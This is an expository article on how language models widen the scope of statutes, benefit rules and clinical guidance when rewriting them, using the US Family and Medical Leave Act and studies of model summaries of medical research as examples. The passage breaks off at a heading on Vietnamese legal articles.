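# How language models widen the scope of regulatory and clinical text when they rewrite it, and how to catch it

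## What sets the scope of a rule, and the ways a rewrite can widen it

The scope of a statement is the set of people, cases, places and times it covers. A limit is any wording that narrows that set, such as an eligibility condition, an exception, a threshold, a dose or a deadline. Scope expansion happens when a rewrite covers cases that its source does not. When a large language model rewrites a statute, benefit rule, clinical guideline or research abstract in plain words, it can turn a right that a legislature gave to some employees into a right of employees in general, or a result from one group of trial participants into a general fact about patients.

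People act on these rewrites. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) warns that clinicians and trainees who rely on chatbot summaries that omit the original qualifiers may prescribe unsafe or inappropriate treatments. In employment law, a reader can put herself at risk by staying away from work because she believes she has a right that she does not have. Human writers make the same mistake, and Peters and Chin-Yee cite several studies in which scientists and science reporters overstated findings.

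A checker needs to know what a rule covers before judging whether a rewrite has widened it. In legal text, working that out can take some effort.

### A leave law and a flawed rewrite

The Family and Medical Leave Act, which Congress passed in 1993, gives some employees in the United States job-protected leave for family and medical reasons. Employers may leave it unpaid. The central passage, section 2612(a)(1) of the U.S. Code's *Title 29—Labor*, begins "Subject to section 2613 of this title and subsection (d)(3)". After that comes the right itself: "an eligible employee shall be entitled to a total of 12 workweeks of leave". Congress attached a period ("during any 12-month period") and a closed list of reasons:

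- the birth of a son or daughter, and care for that child;
- the placement of a child with the employee for adoption or foster care;
- care for a spouse, son, daughter or parent who has a serious health condition;
- the employee's own serious health condition, if it prevents the employee from doing the job;
- certain needs that arise when a spouse, son, daughter or parent is on active military duty abroad, or about to go.

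A sixth reason, tied to a public health emergency, expired on 31 December 2020. Under paragraph (2), the right to take leave for the first two reasons, a birth or a placement, ends 12 months after the event.

The meaning of "eligible employee" sits one section earlier, in section 2611(2) of the U.S. Code. To qualify, a person needs at least 12 months with the employer and "at least 1,250 hours of service" in the previous 12 months. Congress then shut out two groups. One is federal staff whose leave comes under title 5 of the Code. The other is people at a worksite with fewer than 50 employees, if the employer has fewer than 50 in total within 75 miles of that site. (Airline crews have their own test of hours.)

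The words "subject to" refer to section 2613 of the U.S. Code, under which an employer may ask for a certificate from a health care provider when the reason for the leave is a serious health condition. An employer who doubts the certificate may require a second opinion, at the employer's expense.

Now take this rewrite, composed for illustration and not the output of any model:

> Employees can take 12 weeks of leave each year to care for a new child or a sick family member.

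The rewrite would suit a staff-room poster, and an employee would have no obvious reason to distrust it, but it covers far more people than the law does. *Employee and Worksite Perspectives of the FMLA* (Brown, Herr and colleagues, 2020) used a 2018 national survey to estimate that 56 percent of US employees were eligible. The rewrite also includes the other 44 percent. Of all employees, 21 percent had too few hours or too short a time with their employer, 15 percent worked at too small a site, and another 7 percent did not meet either requirement. Among workers who earned less than $15 an hour, 38 percent were eligible, compared with 63 percent of those who earned more, so the poster would mislead low-paid staff more often.

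### The parts of a rule

A rule of this kind answers six questions: who, under which conditions, with which exceptions, for how long, with what force, and to do what. Write *x* for a person and *t* for a moment in time, and the whole thing fits into one sentence:

> For every person *x* and every time *t*: if *x* meets the conditions C at *t*, and *x* does not fall under an exception E, and *t* lies within the period T, then *x* may do A at *t*.

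In symbols, that is ∀x ∀t [ (C(x,t) ∧ ¬E(x,t) ∧ t ∈ T) → May(x, A, t) ].

For the parent of a newborn, C is the 12 months of employment, the 1,250 hours and the birth. E is the two excluded groups. T is the first 12 months of the child's life. A is being away from work for up to a total of 12 workweeks in any 12-month period.

"May" marks the force of the rule, meaning how strongly a statement commits or permits. It is rather weak for Congress's wording, "shall be entitled", which lets the employee take the leave and bars the employer from refusing it. Statements of fact have force too. "The drug may lower blood pressure" commits its writer to less than "the drug lowers blood pressure".

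C, E and T all narrow the rule, and drafters rarely put them in one place. In the leave law, most of C and E are inside a definition, T has its own paragraph, and a further condition is in section 2613. The opening words of 2612(a)(1) don't refer to some limits at all, such as section 2612(f), under which an employer of both a husband and wife may limit them to a combined 12 weeks of leave for a new child.

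"Eligible employee" is what lawyers call a defined term. Its meaning in the document comes from a definition, often in another section, not from ordinary usage. Defined terms help drafters keep rules short, but they make rewriting risky. Deleting the word "eligible" removes four separate tests from the rule.

### Why a shorter rule can make a bigger claim

A rule with fewer words often claims more, because of how quantifiers work. A quantifier is a word or phrase for how many members of a group the writer means, such as "every", "most", "some" or "no". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Quantifiers* says the idea that a quantifier expresses a relation between two terms is at least implicit in Aristotle. In "every eligible employee may take leave", the two terms refer to the eligible employees and the people who may take leave, and "every" means that the first group is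 wholly inside the second.

Deleting "eligible" widens the first group to all employees. This makes the claim broader and, here, false, because not all employees belong to the second group.

In logic, one text entails another when the first cannot be true unless the second is also true. "Every employee may take leave" entails "every eligible employee may take leave", but the second does not entail the first. A faithful rewrite is one that its source entails, so a rewrite that drops "eligible" from the second sentence is not faithful.

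"No" works the same way. Suppose a shop has a rule that no employee under 18 may use the meat slicer. Without "under 18", the rule bans every employee from using the slicer.

Deleting a qualifier from a "some" statement weakens it. If some patients with severe asthma improved, then some patients improved, so the shorter sentence passes the entailment test. It may still mislead, since a reader could well picture patients with asthma of every severity. Deleting a qualifier from a "most" statement produces a claim that is neither stronger nor weaker than the original. Most participants over 65 may have improved while most participants overall did not.

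All of these deletions are from the first term. *Monotonicity and reasoning with determiners*, a set of course notes from Leipzig University, classifies both "every" and "some" as upward monotone in the second term, meaning that a true sentence stays true when the second group grows. If every eligible employee may take unpaid leave, then every eligible employee may take leave. "No" doesn't follow this pattern. "No patient should take more than two tablets a day" limits the dose, and deleting the dose turns the sentence into a ban on the tablets.

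Removing the time limit from a permission can widen its scope even when the original logically entails the rewrite. "Parents may take leave within 12 months of the birth" entails "Parents may take leave" if the shorter sentence means only that they may take it at some time. But almost everyone reads the shorter sentence as permission to take leave at any time. The formula above includes "every time *t*" so that times count as cases. A rewrite without the 12-month limit then visibly covers more cases than its source.

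### Statements with no quantifier at all

Plain-language writers seldom use the word "every", but readers take a plural noun with no quantifier to cover everyone it names, which makes it an implicit universal. A rewrite therefore widens a rule when it drops the noun's condition. Readers would apply "Employees can take 12 weeks of leave" to all employees. A U.S. Department of Labor (2025) flyer also omits the quantifier but keeps the condition: "Eligible employees can take up to 12 workweeks". The statute has no "every" either, and its phrase "an eligible employee" means anyone who meets the definition.

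Descriptive prose uses a looser form of generalization called the generic, an unquantified present-tense statement about a whole kind, such as "statins reduce heart attacks". Speakers accept "insects have six legs", which is true of almost all insects, but they also accept "mosquitoes carry malaria", which is true of fewer than 1 percent of mosquitoes (Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues, 2024, *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?*). Many linguists analyse such sentences as if they contained an unpronounced operator that works somewhat like "most" or "generally", but they disagree about what the operator means and even about whether it exists.

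How people reason from generics is better understood. Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues describe earlier research in which people often accepted a statement with "all" when the generic version sounded right, even though there were exceptions. Other researchers have found the same effect in language models. People also seem to go from "some" to "most", and even to "all", when the property is striking or dangerous.

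Quantifier drift is a change in how many members of a group a statement covers as people reword it. It usually happens through vague wording. For example, a study reports that a certain share of its participants improved, and a summary says only that "patients improve". Readers then assume that a larger share improved than the study reported.

Peters and Chin-Yee looked for generics in summaries of research, along with two other ways of broadening a finding. The first is changing the past tense to the present. "Participants improved" describes a particular sample at the time of the study, while "participants improve" implies that the result also holds here and now. The past tense can therefore limit a claim to a particular time without readers noticing. The second is turning a description into advice. In their example, about cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) for obsessive-compulsive disorder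 (OCD), "OCD patients benefit from CBT" becomes "CBT should be recommended for OCD patients". The original researchers may have deliberately avoided giving advice because they thought the evidence was too weak to support it.

### Entitlements, prohibitions and exemptions

When a rewriter widens an entitlement, people come to believe they have rights that they lack. Many employees already make this mistake about family and medical leave. Brown and colleagues found that 27 percent of employees said they were eligible although their own answers about hours, length of service and worksite suggested they were not.

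A lawsuit over the same statute shows what that can lead to. The personnel manual of the Kalamazoo County Road Commission, a public employer in Michigan, described the employees covered by the Act as "full-time employees" who worked for the Commission and had 1,250 hours in the previous 12 months. It did not mention the 50-employee test, which the Commission did not meet. In August 2011, on the morning an assignment was due, an employee named Terry Tilley had symptoms he feared were a heart attack. He went to hospital and missed the deadline, and the Commission fired him, partly for missing it.

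In *Terry Tilley v. Kalamazoo Cnty Road Comm, et al* (2015), Judge Matthew Leitman wrote for a federal appeals court that Tilley was not an eligible employee under the law. But the Commission's manual contained an "unambiguous and unqualified statement" that people in his position had coverage. Tilley could therefore try to hold the Commission to that statement under equitable estoppel, which can stop an employer from denying eligibility after it has misled someone. He needed to show a definite misrepresentation, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting harm. The judges found enough evidence of each for the claim to continue, but they did not decide that he should win. Leitman also pointed out that the Commission could easily have avoided the problem by adding the 50-employee condition to its manual, as other employers had done in their handbooks.

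The manual was also too narrow, because Congress never required full-time work. Brown and colleagues put the 1,250 hours at about 24 hours a week. The court did not need to discuss this second error.

Widening a prohibition stops people from doing things the original text allowed. Suppose a leaflet warns people with severe kidney disease against a painkiller, and a rewrite drops the word "severe". Patients with mild kidney disease then go without a treatment that the leaflet never ruled out for them. An editor may accept the wider warning as caution, and the error is hard to discover later because few patients complain about missing a medicine they never asked for.

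Widening an exemption narrows the rule it limits, as two provisions of the leave law show. The worksite exclusion applies only if the employer has fewer than 50 employees within 75 miles. The plausible summary "People at worksites with fewer than 50 employees do not qualify" takes the right away from a clerk in a ten-person branch whose employer has 200 more people across town. Under section 2614(b), an employer may refuse to give a salaried employee in the best-paid 10 percent the old job back, but only if the refusal is necessary to prevent "substantial and grievous economic injury" to the employer's operations and the employee receives notice. Rewriting this as "employers need not hold jobs open for highly paid staff" drops both conditions, so more employees lose the right to return. A checker who asks only whether a rewrite gives more people a right would miss both errors.

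### Kinds of change

The table sorts the changes by the part of the rule they affect. An asterisk marks an example written for the table because the flawed rewrite above doesn't contain one. The last row uses the example from Peters and Chin-Yee.

| Change | Source | Rewrite | What the rewrite newly covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifier removed or widened | 56 percent of US employees are eligible (Brown and colleagues) | "US employees are eligible"* | The 44 percent who are not |
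| Eligibility dropped | "an eligible employee" | "Employees" | Anyone who fails the definition, such as a recent hire |
| Exception dropped | Federal staff under title 5 do not count as eligible | No exception | Those federal staff |
| Time limit dropped | Leave for a new child ends 12 months after the birth or placement | "each year to care for a new child" | A parent whose child turned one last month |
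| Threshold dropped | 12 months of employment and at least 1,250 hours | "Employees with a year's service can take leave"* | Someone who has worked ten hours a week for years |
| Force raised | The employer "may require" a certificate | "Employees must provide a doctor's certificate"* | Employees whose employer asks for none |
| Defined term replaced by an everyday word | A "spouse", "son or daughter" or "parent" with a "serious health condition" | "a sick family member" | A brother in hospital; a daughter with a cold |
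| "Subject to" reference dropped | "Subject to section 2613" | No reference | An employee who ignores a request for a certificate |
| "And" or "or" changed | 12 months of employment and 1,250 hours | "12 months of employment or 1,250 hours"* | A full-time employee hired eight months ago |
| Finding turned into advice | "OCD patients benefit from CBT" | "CBT should be recommended for OCD patients" (Peters and Chin-Yee) | Treatment decisions that the study did not examine |

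The rows overlap. In the flawed rewrite, the single word "Employees" drops the eligibility condition, the exceptions and the thresholds, so counting edited words is a poor way to tell how many limits were lost.

The table includes "Force raised" because changing "may" to "must" in practice affects how many people a rule covers. Under "may require", employers comply with the law whether or not they ask for certificates. "Must provide" puts a duty on the staff of every employer, including those whose employer never asked.

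Replacing defined terms is the change that a fluent writer is most likely to regard as an improvement. In the statute, a son or daughter is under 18, or is older and incapable of self-care because of a disability. A parent is a biological parent or someone who stood in for one. A serious health condition involves an inpatient stay or continuing treatment by a health care provider. "A sick family member" also covers siblings, grandparents and most adult children, and it covers illnesses as minor as a cold. The phrase matches a common misconception about the law, so it would not correct readers who hold it. In the survey that Brown and colleagues analysed, 64 percent of employees thought that a sibling's serious illness was a valid reason for leave, 59 percent thought so of a grandparent's and 56 percent of a grandchild's.

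The connectives in the flawed rewrite are a milder problem. Congress gave employees a single total of 12 workweeks for "one or more" of the listed reasons. "A new child or a sick family member" could mean the same thing, but a reader could also take it to mean 12 weeks for each. The phrase "each year" is also imprecise, since the leave year can be a calendar year, a fiscal year or a year that starts on the employee's work anniversary, as the U.S. Department of Labor's *Help for Health Care Providers* explains. That imprecision does little harm on its own, but next to "a new child" it suggests that the employee gets another 12 weeks every year for as long as the child counts as new.

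### Narrowing, invention and harmless shortening

The flawed rewrite also omits leave for an employee's own illness, leave for needs that arise from a relative's military duty, and the separate right to 26 workweeks of leave to care for an injured servicemember. The worst of these omissions is the employee's own illness. Brown, Herr and colleagues (2020), in *Employee and Worksite Perspectives of the Family and Medical Leave Act*, found that it accounted for 51 percent of leaves, compared with 25 percent for a new child. An employee about to start chemotherapy could read the poster and conclude that the law didn't entitle her to leave.

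So the rewrite covers some people the statute excludes and leaves out others it covers. Calling the whole sentence "too broad" would be correct but would miss the people it wrongly leaves out. Each part of the rule needs to be checked for both errors, for instance with boundary cases, which are invented people who fall just inside or just outside one limit.

Scope expansion is different from invented content, although both produce false statements. As a rough test, if restoring a limit such as "eligible employees" or "within 12 months of the birth" makes the sentence true, the rewrite expanded the scope. If a claim has to be deleted, the writer invented it. A promise of 12 weeks at full pay would be an invention, because nothing in the passage grants full pay and section 2612(c) expressly allows unpaid leave. Almost every word of the flawed rewrite derives from the statute, so a reviewer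 looking for made-up facts could approve it. The test is less clear in borderline cases. "Family member" is too broad a term, but "family members, including brothers and sisters" is an invention.

A rewrite can also broaden a study's finding, and so be unfaithful to the study, yet still be correct in light of other evidence. There is much less room for this with a statute, because the wording of the law creates the right. Peters and Chin-Yee counted any broadening beyond the original text as overgeneralisation, a standard that suits anyone who has asked for a summary of one particular text. They did not assess whether the broader conclusions in the original papers had good support, and they accept that generics and present-tense claims are sometimes justified and even necessary when scientists write for the public.

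A deletion is harmless when every case the rewrite could apply to already meets the deleted condition, which is often true. The public-health reason in section 2612 lapsed in 2020, so a rewriter today loses nothing by leaving it out. Subsection (d)(3) concerns staff of the Government Accountability Office and the Library of Congress, so a leaflet for anyone else can omit it. Leaving out the reference to section 2613 matters only for the half of the rewrite about sick relatives, because employers may not ask for a certificate when the leave is to bond with a new child, according to the Department of Labor's advice for health care providers.

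A rule can also omit a condition without misleading anyone if all its readers meet that condition. A company with 3,000 people in one building, for example, could drop the worksite test from its handbook. The same omission was highly misleading in the handbook of the Road Commission in Kalamazoo.

Official summaries can be short and still keep a rule's limits. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #28* (2025) includes "eligible employees of covered employers" in its opening description. The Congressional Research Service's *The Family and Medical Leave Act* (2015) describes leave for a newborn in only a few words and still includes the 12-month limit. But even official summaries can change a rule's scope slightly. In the Department of Labor's flyer, leave for one's own condition is for an employee who is "unable to work", while in the statute it is for an employee who cannot perform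 the functions of his or her own position. On a literal reading of the flyer, a roofer with a broken ankle would not qualify if he could answer telephones all day. The fact sheet's word "eligible" preserves the rule's scope exactly, but a reader who does not know the four tests behind it cannot tell from that description whether she has the right to leave.

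## How often rewrites of clinical text change its scope

Scope expansion is convenient to count in clinical research because a trial report usually ends with a conclusion of one or two heavily qualified sentences, which can be compared with a model's summary. Peters and Chin-Yee made this comparison for 4,900 summaries from ten language models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full articles. They looked for generic claims, shifts from past to present tense, and descriptions turned into advice. Six of the ten models significantly broadened their sources' claims, and the worst did so in most of its summaries.

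### How Peters and Chin-Yee counted

Half of the 200 abstracts came from four medical journals (the *Lancet*, the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA* and the *BMJ*), and half came from journals that cover many sciences, such as *Nature* and *Science*. Peters and Chin-Yee took the 25 most recent research abstracts from each journal, working back from December 2023, so they had little room to choose texts that models would handle badly. The 100 full articles were all clinical studies.

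Two coders read every source and every summary. They marked a text "generalized" if its claims about results contained at least one of the three broad forms, and "restricted" otherwise. A third researcher, who did not know where the summaries came from, recoded 100 texts. Agreement was between 0.79 and 0.95 on the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

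A rewrite can widen a cautious source more than a broad one, and clinical sources tend to be cautious. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion. The figure for all 200 abstracts was 108, so 88 of the 100 from other journals must have contained one, which left little room to widen them by this measure. When simply asked for a summary, GPT-4 Turbo produced broad conclusions for 50 of the medical abstracts, up from 20, but for only 91 of the others, up from 88.

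### What happened to the dulaglutide conclusion

According to one trial report, 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide, an injected diabetes drug, taken once a week "was superior to placebo in improving glycaemic control" (keeping blood sugar in range) over 26 weeks. The participants were youths with type 2 diabetes, whether or not they were also taking metformin or basal insulin, and the drug had no effect on their body mass index. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B summarised this as dulaglutide "is an effective and safe treatment option" for glycaemic control in youths with type 2 diabetes.

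| Trial's conclusion | Summary | What the summary newly covers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 or 1.5 mg | No dose | A teenager on 3 mg |
| Once a week | No schedule | Injections at any other interval |
| Better than placebo | "effective" | A choice between dulaglutide and another drug |
| Through 26 weeks | No period | The second year of treatment |
| With or without metformin or basal insulin | No other treatment mentioned | Someone who also takes a different diabetes drug |
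| "was superior" | "is" | Patients now, outside the trial |
| No effect on body mass index | Not mentioned | Nothing directly, though a reader may expect weight loss |
| Nothing about safety | "safe" | Any question about harm |

The summary kept the age group, the disease and the outcome, so a reviewer who checked only its topic would pass it. The omitted phrase about metformin and insulin narrows the claim only slightly, because it covers people who take those drugs and people who don't. Leaving out the 26 weeks matters much more, since patients may take a diabetes drug for years. The word "safe" is an invented claim unless another part of the abstract supports it.

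In the coding, all eight rows together count as one overgeneralisation.

### Rates by model

The table shows how many summaries of the 100 medical abstracts had a broad conclusion. Twenty of the abstracts already had one. The "accuracy prompt" was an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies. A dash means that Peters and Chin-Yee did not report that combination.

| Model | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
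|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |

The paper's abstract reports that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralised in 26 to 73 percent of cases. Those percentages are the increase over the 20 of 100 original abstracts that already had broad conclusions. They understate the effect on cautious abstracts, because only the other 80 could become broad. With the simple prompt, LLaMA 3.3 added a broad conclusion to 71 of those 80 (89 percent), ChatGPT-4o to 48 (60 percent) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 14 (18 percent). No newer model, with any prompt, narrowed more than seven abstracts.

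Peters and Chin-Yee report that three Claude models and GPT-3.5 Turbo did not differ significantly from the originals, and they suggest using Claude to summarise science. The evidence is fairly good for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but thin for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which doubled the number of broad conclusions from 20 to 40. That increase narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.064), while ChatGPT-4.5's increase was significant (p = 0.047) with 41 broad conclusions, a difference of one summary in a hundred.

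The newer models did worse on average, but not consistently. With the simple prompt, the four older models averaged about 39 broad summaries and the six newer ones 52, but ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 account for the whole increase. The other four newer models each produced fewer broad summaries than GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA 2. The number rose with each Claude version, from 19 to 31 to 40, while in the GPT family it rose and then fell. A buyer therefore can't assume that the next version of a model will be better or worse at this.

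### Comparison with expert summaries

Scientists and journalists overstate findings too, so a model's rate of overstatement is more informative when compared with a human rate. In *NEJM Journal Watch*, specialists write short summaries of medical papers for other doctors. Peters and Chin-Yee compared its summaries of the 100 clinical articles with 600 summaries of the same articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4 (which ran on GPT-4 Turbo), ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek.

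The specialists did not significantly broaden the articles, but the models did. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the specialists' (95 percent confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Odds are the number of summaries with a broad conclusion divided by the number without one, so this doesn't mean the models were about five times as likely to draw one. If 20 percent of the specialists' summaries had been broad, an odds ratio of 4.85 would put the models at about 55 percent.

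The single figure also combines models with very different results. The paper's regression coefficients convert to odds ratios of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. Four of the six sets of model summaries came from some form of GPT-4 Turbo, which lowered the combined figure. The comparison included no Claude or LLaMA models.

The human writers were also a strong comparison group, because they were specialists writing for colleagues. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that press officers and marketing staff have more reason to exaggerate, so 4.85 measures the gap between these models and good human work, not the gap between models and whoever writes a hospital's leaflets.

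### Asking for accuracy, and turning down the temperature

Most models drew broad conclusions more often when the prompt asked for accuracy. Across the abstracts, the accuracy prompt nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with the simple prompt (odds ratio 1.90, interval 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek's count of broad summaries rose from 46 to 87. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, with a drop from 31 to 24. A third prompt, which told the model to "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", made no significant difference overall, although DeepSeek's count rose to 68.

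Peters and Chin-Yee guess that the cause is similar to what happens when people try not to think of a pink elephant, but they note that this is untested. The prompt asked for accuracy in general and named no limits to keep, so we can infer little from the result about a prompt that lists the dose, the age group and the 26 weeks.

Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, reduced broad conclusions. At 0, the lowest setting, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76 percent lower than at 0.7, but only 400 of the summaries were generated at 0. Many chat pages don't let people change the temperature, though programming interfaces usually do. Summaries from chat pages were about as broad as those generated at 0.7, but the companies mostly don't disclose the settings those pages use.

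### What a change of tense can and can't reveal

Peters and Chin-Yee break down the results for the four older models by kind of change. The most common change was from a quantified claim to a generic. Changes from description to advice were rare, at most 10 in 200 summaries. For every model and prompt, the number of overgeneralised summaries equals the number that moved from the past tense to the present, a pattern the paper doesn't discuss. The definitions make this likely, because a generic is always in the present tense and advice nearly always is. So in practice, the headline rates seem to measure whether a summary put a result in the present tense when its source had not.

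Suppose a summary of the dulaglutide trial said "Dulaglutide improved blood sugar in youths with type 2 diabetes". It would count as restricted because it is in the past tense, even though it omits the dose, the schedule, the placebo and the 26 weeks. A summary that kept all those limits and changed only "was superior" to "is superior" would count as an overgeneralisation. For someone deciding whether a leaflet is fit to print, the first summary is probably worse.

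A change of tense can still matter. Rust, Frings and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries*, had GPT-4o put German hospital letters into simple language. One letter recorded blocked heart vessels as an earlier diagnosis, and the model presented them as the patient's current condition. A physician on the panel objected that "2 vessels WERE blocked, not ARE blocked". The team thought the confusion might have arisen because they had removed dates to protect patients' privacy, but a reader of the simplified letter would have believed that she had two blocked vessels.

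The coding also ignores whether other evidence supports a broader claim, and a model has learned from far more papers than the one it is given. *Generics in science communication* (2026), which compares how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret generics, gives some reason to think that models rely on this background knowledge. When DeepSeek-V3.1 rated generic claims, it often justified the rating by citing established knowledge or a consensus. The paper raises the possibility that models overuse generics because they overestimate their credibility. It also gives two reasons not to excuse a generic on the grounds that the broader claim may be true anyway. Even a solid finding can vary between people and settings, which a generic hides, and published studies are a skewed sample because null results often go unpublished.

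The models are also old, dating from 2023 to early 2025, and their makers have since released several generations of successors. The table is a poor guide to any model on sale in late 2026, but anyone with the abstracts and the coding rules could repeat the test.

### GPT-4 and the NHS medicines guide

Unlike a summary, which has to leave things out, a plain-language revision of instructions should keep everything, at least where the instructions matter for safety. Jones, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2026), in *Improving the Understandability of Clinical Guidelines*, tested this kind of revision on the Injectable Medicines Guide, an online guide from the UK's National Health Service (NHS) used mainly by nurses to prepare and give injections.

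The researchers took the 2019 versions of 20 of its guidelines, converted each to plain text with simple formatting marks, and gave it to GPT-4 with instructions to make the text clearer without changing the content. The instructions drew on advice for authors from earlier user tests, and the team refined the wording over several rounds while a pharmacist reviewed selected results. The team also told GPT-4 to keep each revision above 0.9 on a score of how similar its meaning was to the original's. They knew that GPT-4 cannot calculate such a score, but hoped the instruction would keep the edits close to the original. When they computed the scores themselves, 3 of the 20 revisions were below 0.9.

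Three intensive care pharmacists then compared the old and new versions of 153 subsections, on topics such as dilution, flushing and adverse effects. At least one pharmacist found a clinically relevant omission in 30 subsections (20 percent), an addition in 7 (5 percent) and a change of meaning in 18 (12 percent). In most cases only one of the three noticed the change. A subsection can have more than one kind of change, so the share with any of these changes is between 20 and 36 percent.

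The result looks much worse when counted by document. In 18 of the 20 guidelines, all except those for levetiracetam and paracetamol, a pharmacist considered at least one change relevant.

Some of these changes affect scope. GPT-4 left out the information for one of several doses of a medicine, so a nurse could apply the remaining instructions to a dose they were not written for. It strengthened one statement by changing a possible adverse effect to a probable one, and it softened a safety warning. Elsewhere it omitted whole subsections. Other errors do not affect scope. GPT-4 changed "hypotension" to "hypertension", the opposite condition, and "mg/mL" to "mg", which turns a concentration into an amount.

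The researchers caused part of the problem by telling GPT-4 to "remove information about the size of the bags", because they had misread the earlier advice to authors. Of the pharmacists' 12 comments about omissions in the dilution subsections, 6 concerned the missing volume of an infusion bag. A model that follows a mistaken instruction will repeat the mistake in every document, so the 20 percent partly reflects the error in the prompt.

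The benefit was small. The average SMOG score, which estimates the years of education a reader needs, fell from 12.3 to 12.0, and a second formula showed no significant change. The pharmacists found the new version easier to understand in 26 of 60 ratings and the old one easier in 11, but they noted that the new text was sometimes clearer because it left information out. Jones and colleagues conclude that guideline authors should not use current models this way without carefully checking the result.

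### Would newer models do better?

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, almost three years before this study appeared. In *Beyond GPT-4*, a commentary on the study, Nelson and Wright (2026) argue that the errors may come from having one model edit the text once and check its own work. They propose having one model edit, another look for missing content, and ordinary software verify drug names, units and the presence of every section. They also point out that the Injectable Medicines Guide was already well edited, so a model had little to improve. Documents that busy ward staff wrote for their own use might gain more.

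The proposal is sensible, and the software checks would probably have caught "mg/mL" turning into "mg". But Nelson and Wright did not run any tests. They claim that newer models are much better at checking for errors, citing OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5 and a news report about a later model's benchmark scores. Neither source is evidence about whether models drop conditions from medicines guidance. Nelson and Wright also call for new studies with current models.

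Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, tested somewhat newer models on a different task. He had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise the public registry records of 200 completed clinical trials, most of them cancer trials. Each model summarised every record for three audiences: healthcare providers, patients, and payers such as insurers, who decide which treatments to cover. This produced 1,800 summaries of 150 to 200 words. He instructed the models to use only information in the record and to acknowledge missing data, and set the temperature to 0 throughout.

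One annotator scored 51 of the summaries on six qualities, from 1 for a clear violation to 3 for full faithfulness. Summaries scored worst by far on unsupported claims, averaging 1.55. They averaged 2.29 on factual accuracy and 2.73 on the handling of statistics. The three models showed broadly similar patterns of scores. Summaries for patients scored slightly lower on unsupported claims than the others, which Williams attributes to the extra paraphrasing that plain language needs.

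These summaries went beyond their sources despite a low temperature and an explicit ban on outside information. It's hard to tell how much of this was scope expansion, because an "unsupported claim" in this scheme could be either a result stretched to all patients or an explanation of how the drug works that the record never gave. The average is also rough because it comes from one annotator and 51 summaries.

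Williams also scored all 1,800 summaries with a program that estimates the probability that the record entails each sentence. Giving the models related research abstracts raised the average probability by 0.0125. The gain was statistically significant but tiny, and the program's scores had practically no correlation with the annotator's scores for unsupported claims (r = −0.058). The abstracts may therefore not have reduced unsupported claims, the most serious problem he found.

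### Simplified hospital letters

Rust and colleagues used GPT-4o to simplify 20 German letters about heart patients, which came from nine hospitals. The model rewrote each letter twice, once from the whole text and once section by section. Twelve physicians rated the results, with three rating each version. In 85 percent of ratings of the whole-text versions, the physician agreed that the text was correct, and in 78 percent that it was complete. For the section-by-section versions, the figures were 80 and 92 percent. The difference in completeness narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

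Dosages were missing only from the whole-text versions, and the team considered this perhaps the most critical problem. The other method's letters were much longer than the originals, with a median of 866 words compared with 287. Keeping the limits and explaining them takes space, and some of the physicians doubted that patients would cope with the length.

These ratings measure physicians' opinions of whether a letter is complete. A physician may agree that it is complete without noticing that a dose was lost, or disagree only because a follow-up appointment was left out. The team did not count how many of the doses, dates and conditions in the originals were kept in the rewrites.

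Studies of healthcare content written by language models often don't report widened scope as a separate problem. *A systematic review of the limitations of large language models* (Khosravi, Zamaninasab and colleagues, 2026) covers 81 such studies, in which inaccuracy was the most common limitation. The review lists more than 40 limitations, including outdated references, difficult language and power consumption, but not lost conditions or widened scope. It mentions omissions under inaccuracy, together with invented facts and irrelevant material.

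### Why the rates don't combine

These studies can't be averaged into a single rate for how often models widen clinical text, because they measured different things. Peters and Chin-Yee counted whole summaries, Jones and colleagues counted subsections, Rust and colleagues measured the share of favourable ratings, and Williams averaged scores. The unit alone can greatly change the result, as it did for the NHS guidelines, where 20 percent of subsections had an omission and 90 percent of documents had some kind of change.

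The teams also looked for different things, so they could judge the same summary differently without any of them being wrong. The invented past-tense summary that left out dulaglutide's dose and the 26 weeks, for example, would not count as an overgeneralisation in one study, but the pharmacists in another would very likely have recorded an omission. An annotator looking for unsupported claims might have given it full marks on that measure, since everything in it is true of the trial, and taken points off under a different heading.

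Three of the studies tested GPT-4o, so comparing its results shows the effect of the method with the model held roughly constant. With the simple prompt, it produced a broad conclusion for 65 of 100 medical abstracts. Physicians called its simplified letters correct in 80 to 85 percent of ratings. In the trial summaries, it was one of the models that together averaged poorly on unsupported claims. The first two figures could lead someone choosing a model to opposite decisions about GPT-4o.

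The rate for a particular set of leaflets would have to be measured on those leaflets, by listing the limits in each source and counting how many remain in the rewrite. None of these teams made such a list, and none tested drug labels or consent forms.

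## How often rewrites of laws and benefit rules change their scope

The most direct count of dropped limits in legal text comes from Vietnam, where law students found 85 omitted exceptions in 480 plain-language explanations of statutes. Most other tests on laws and benefit rules score general accuracy or completeness, which can show that a model left something out but not whether the omission widened the rule.

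### Sixty Vietnamese legal articles

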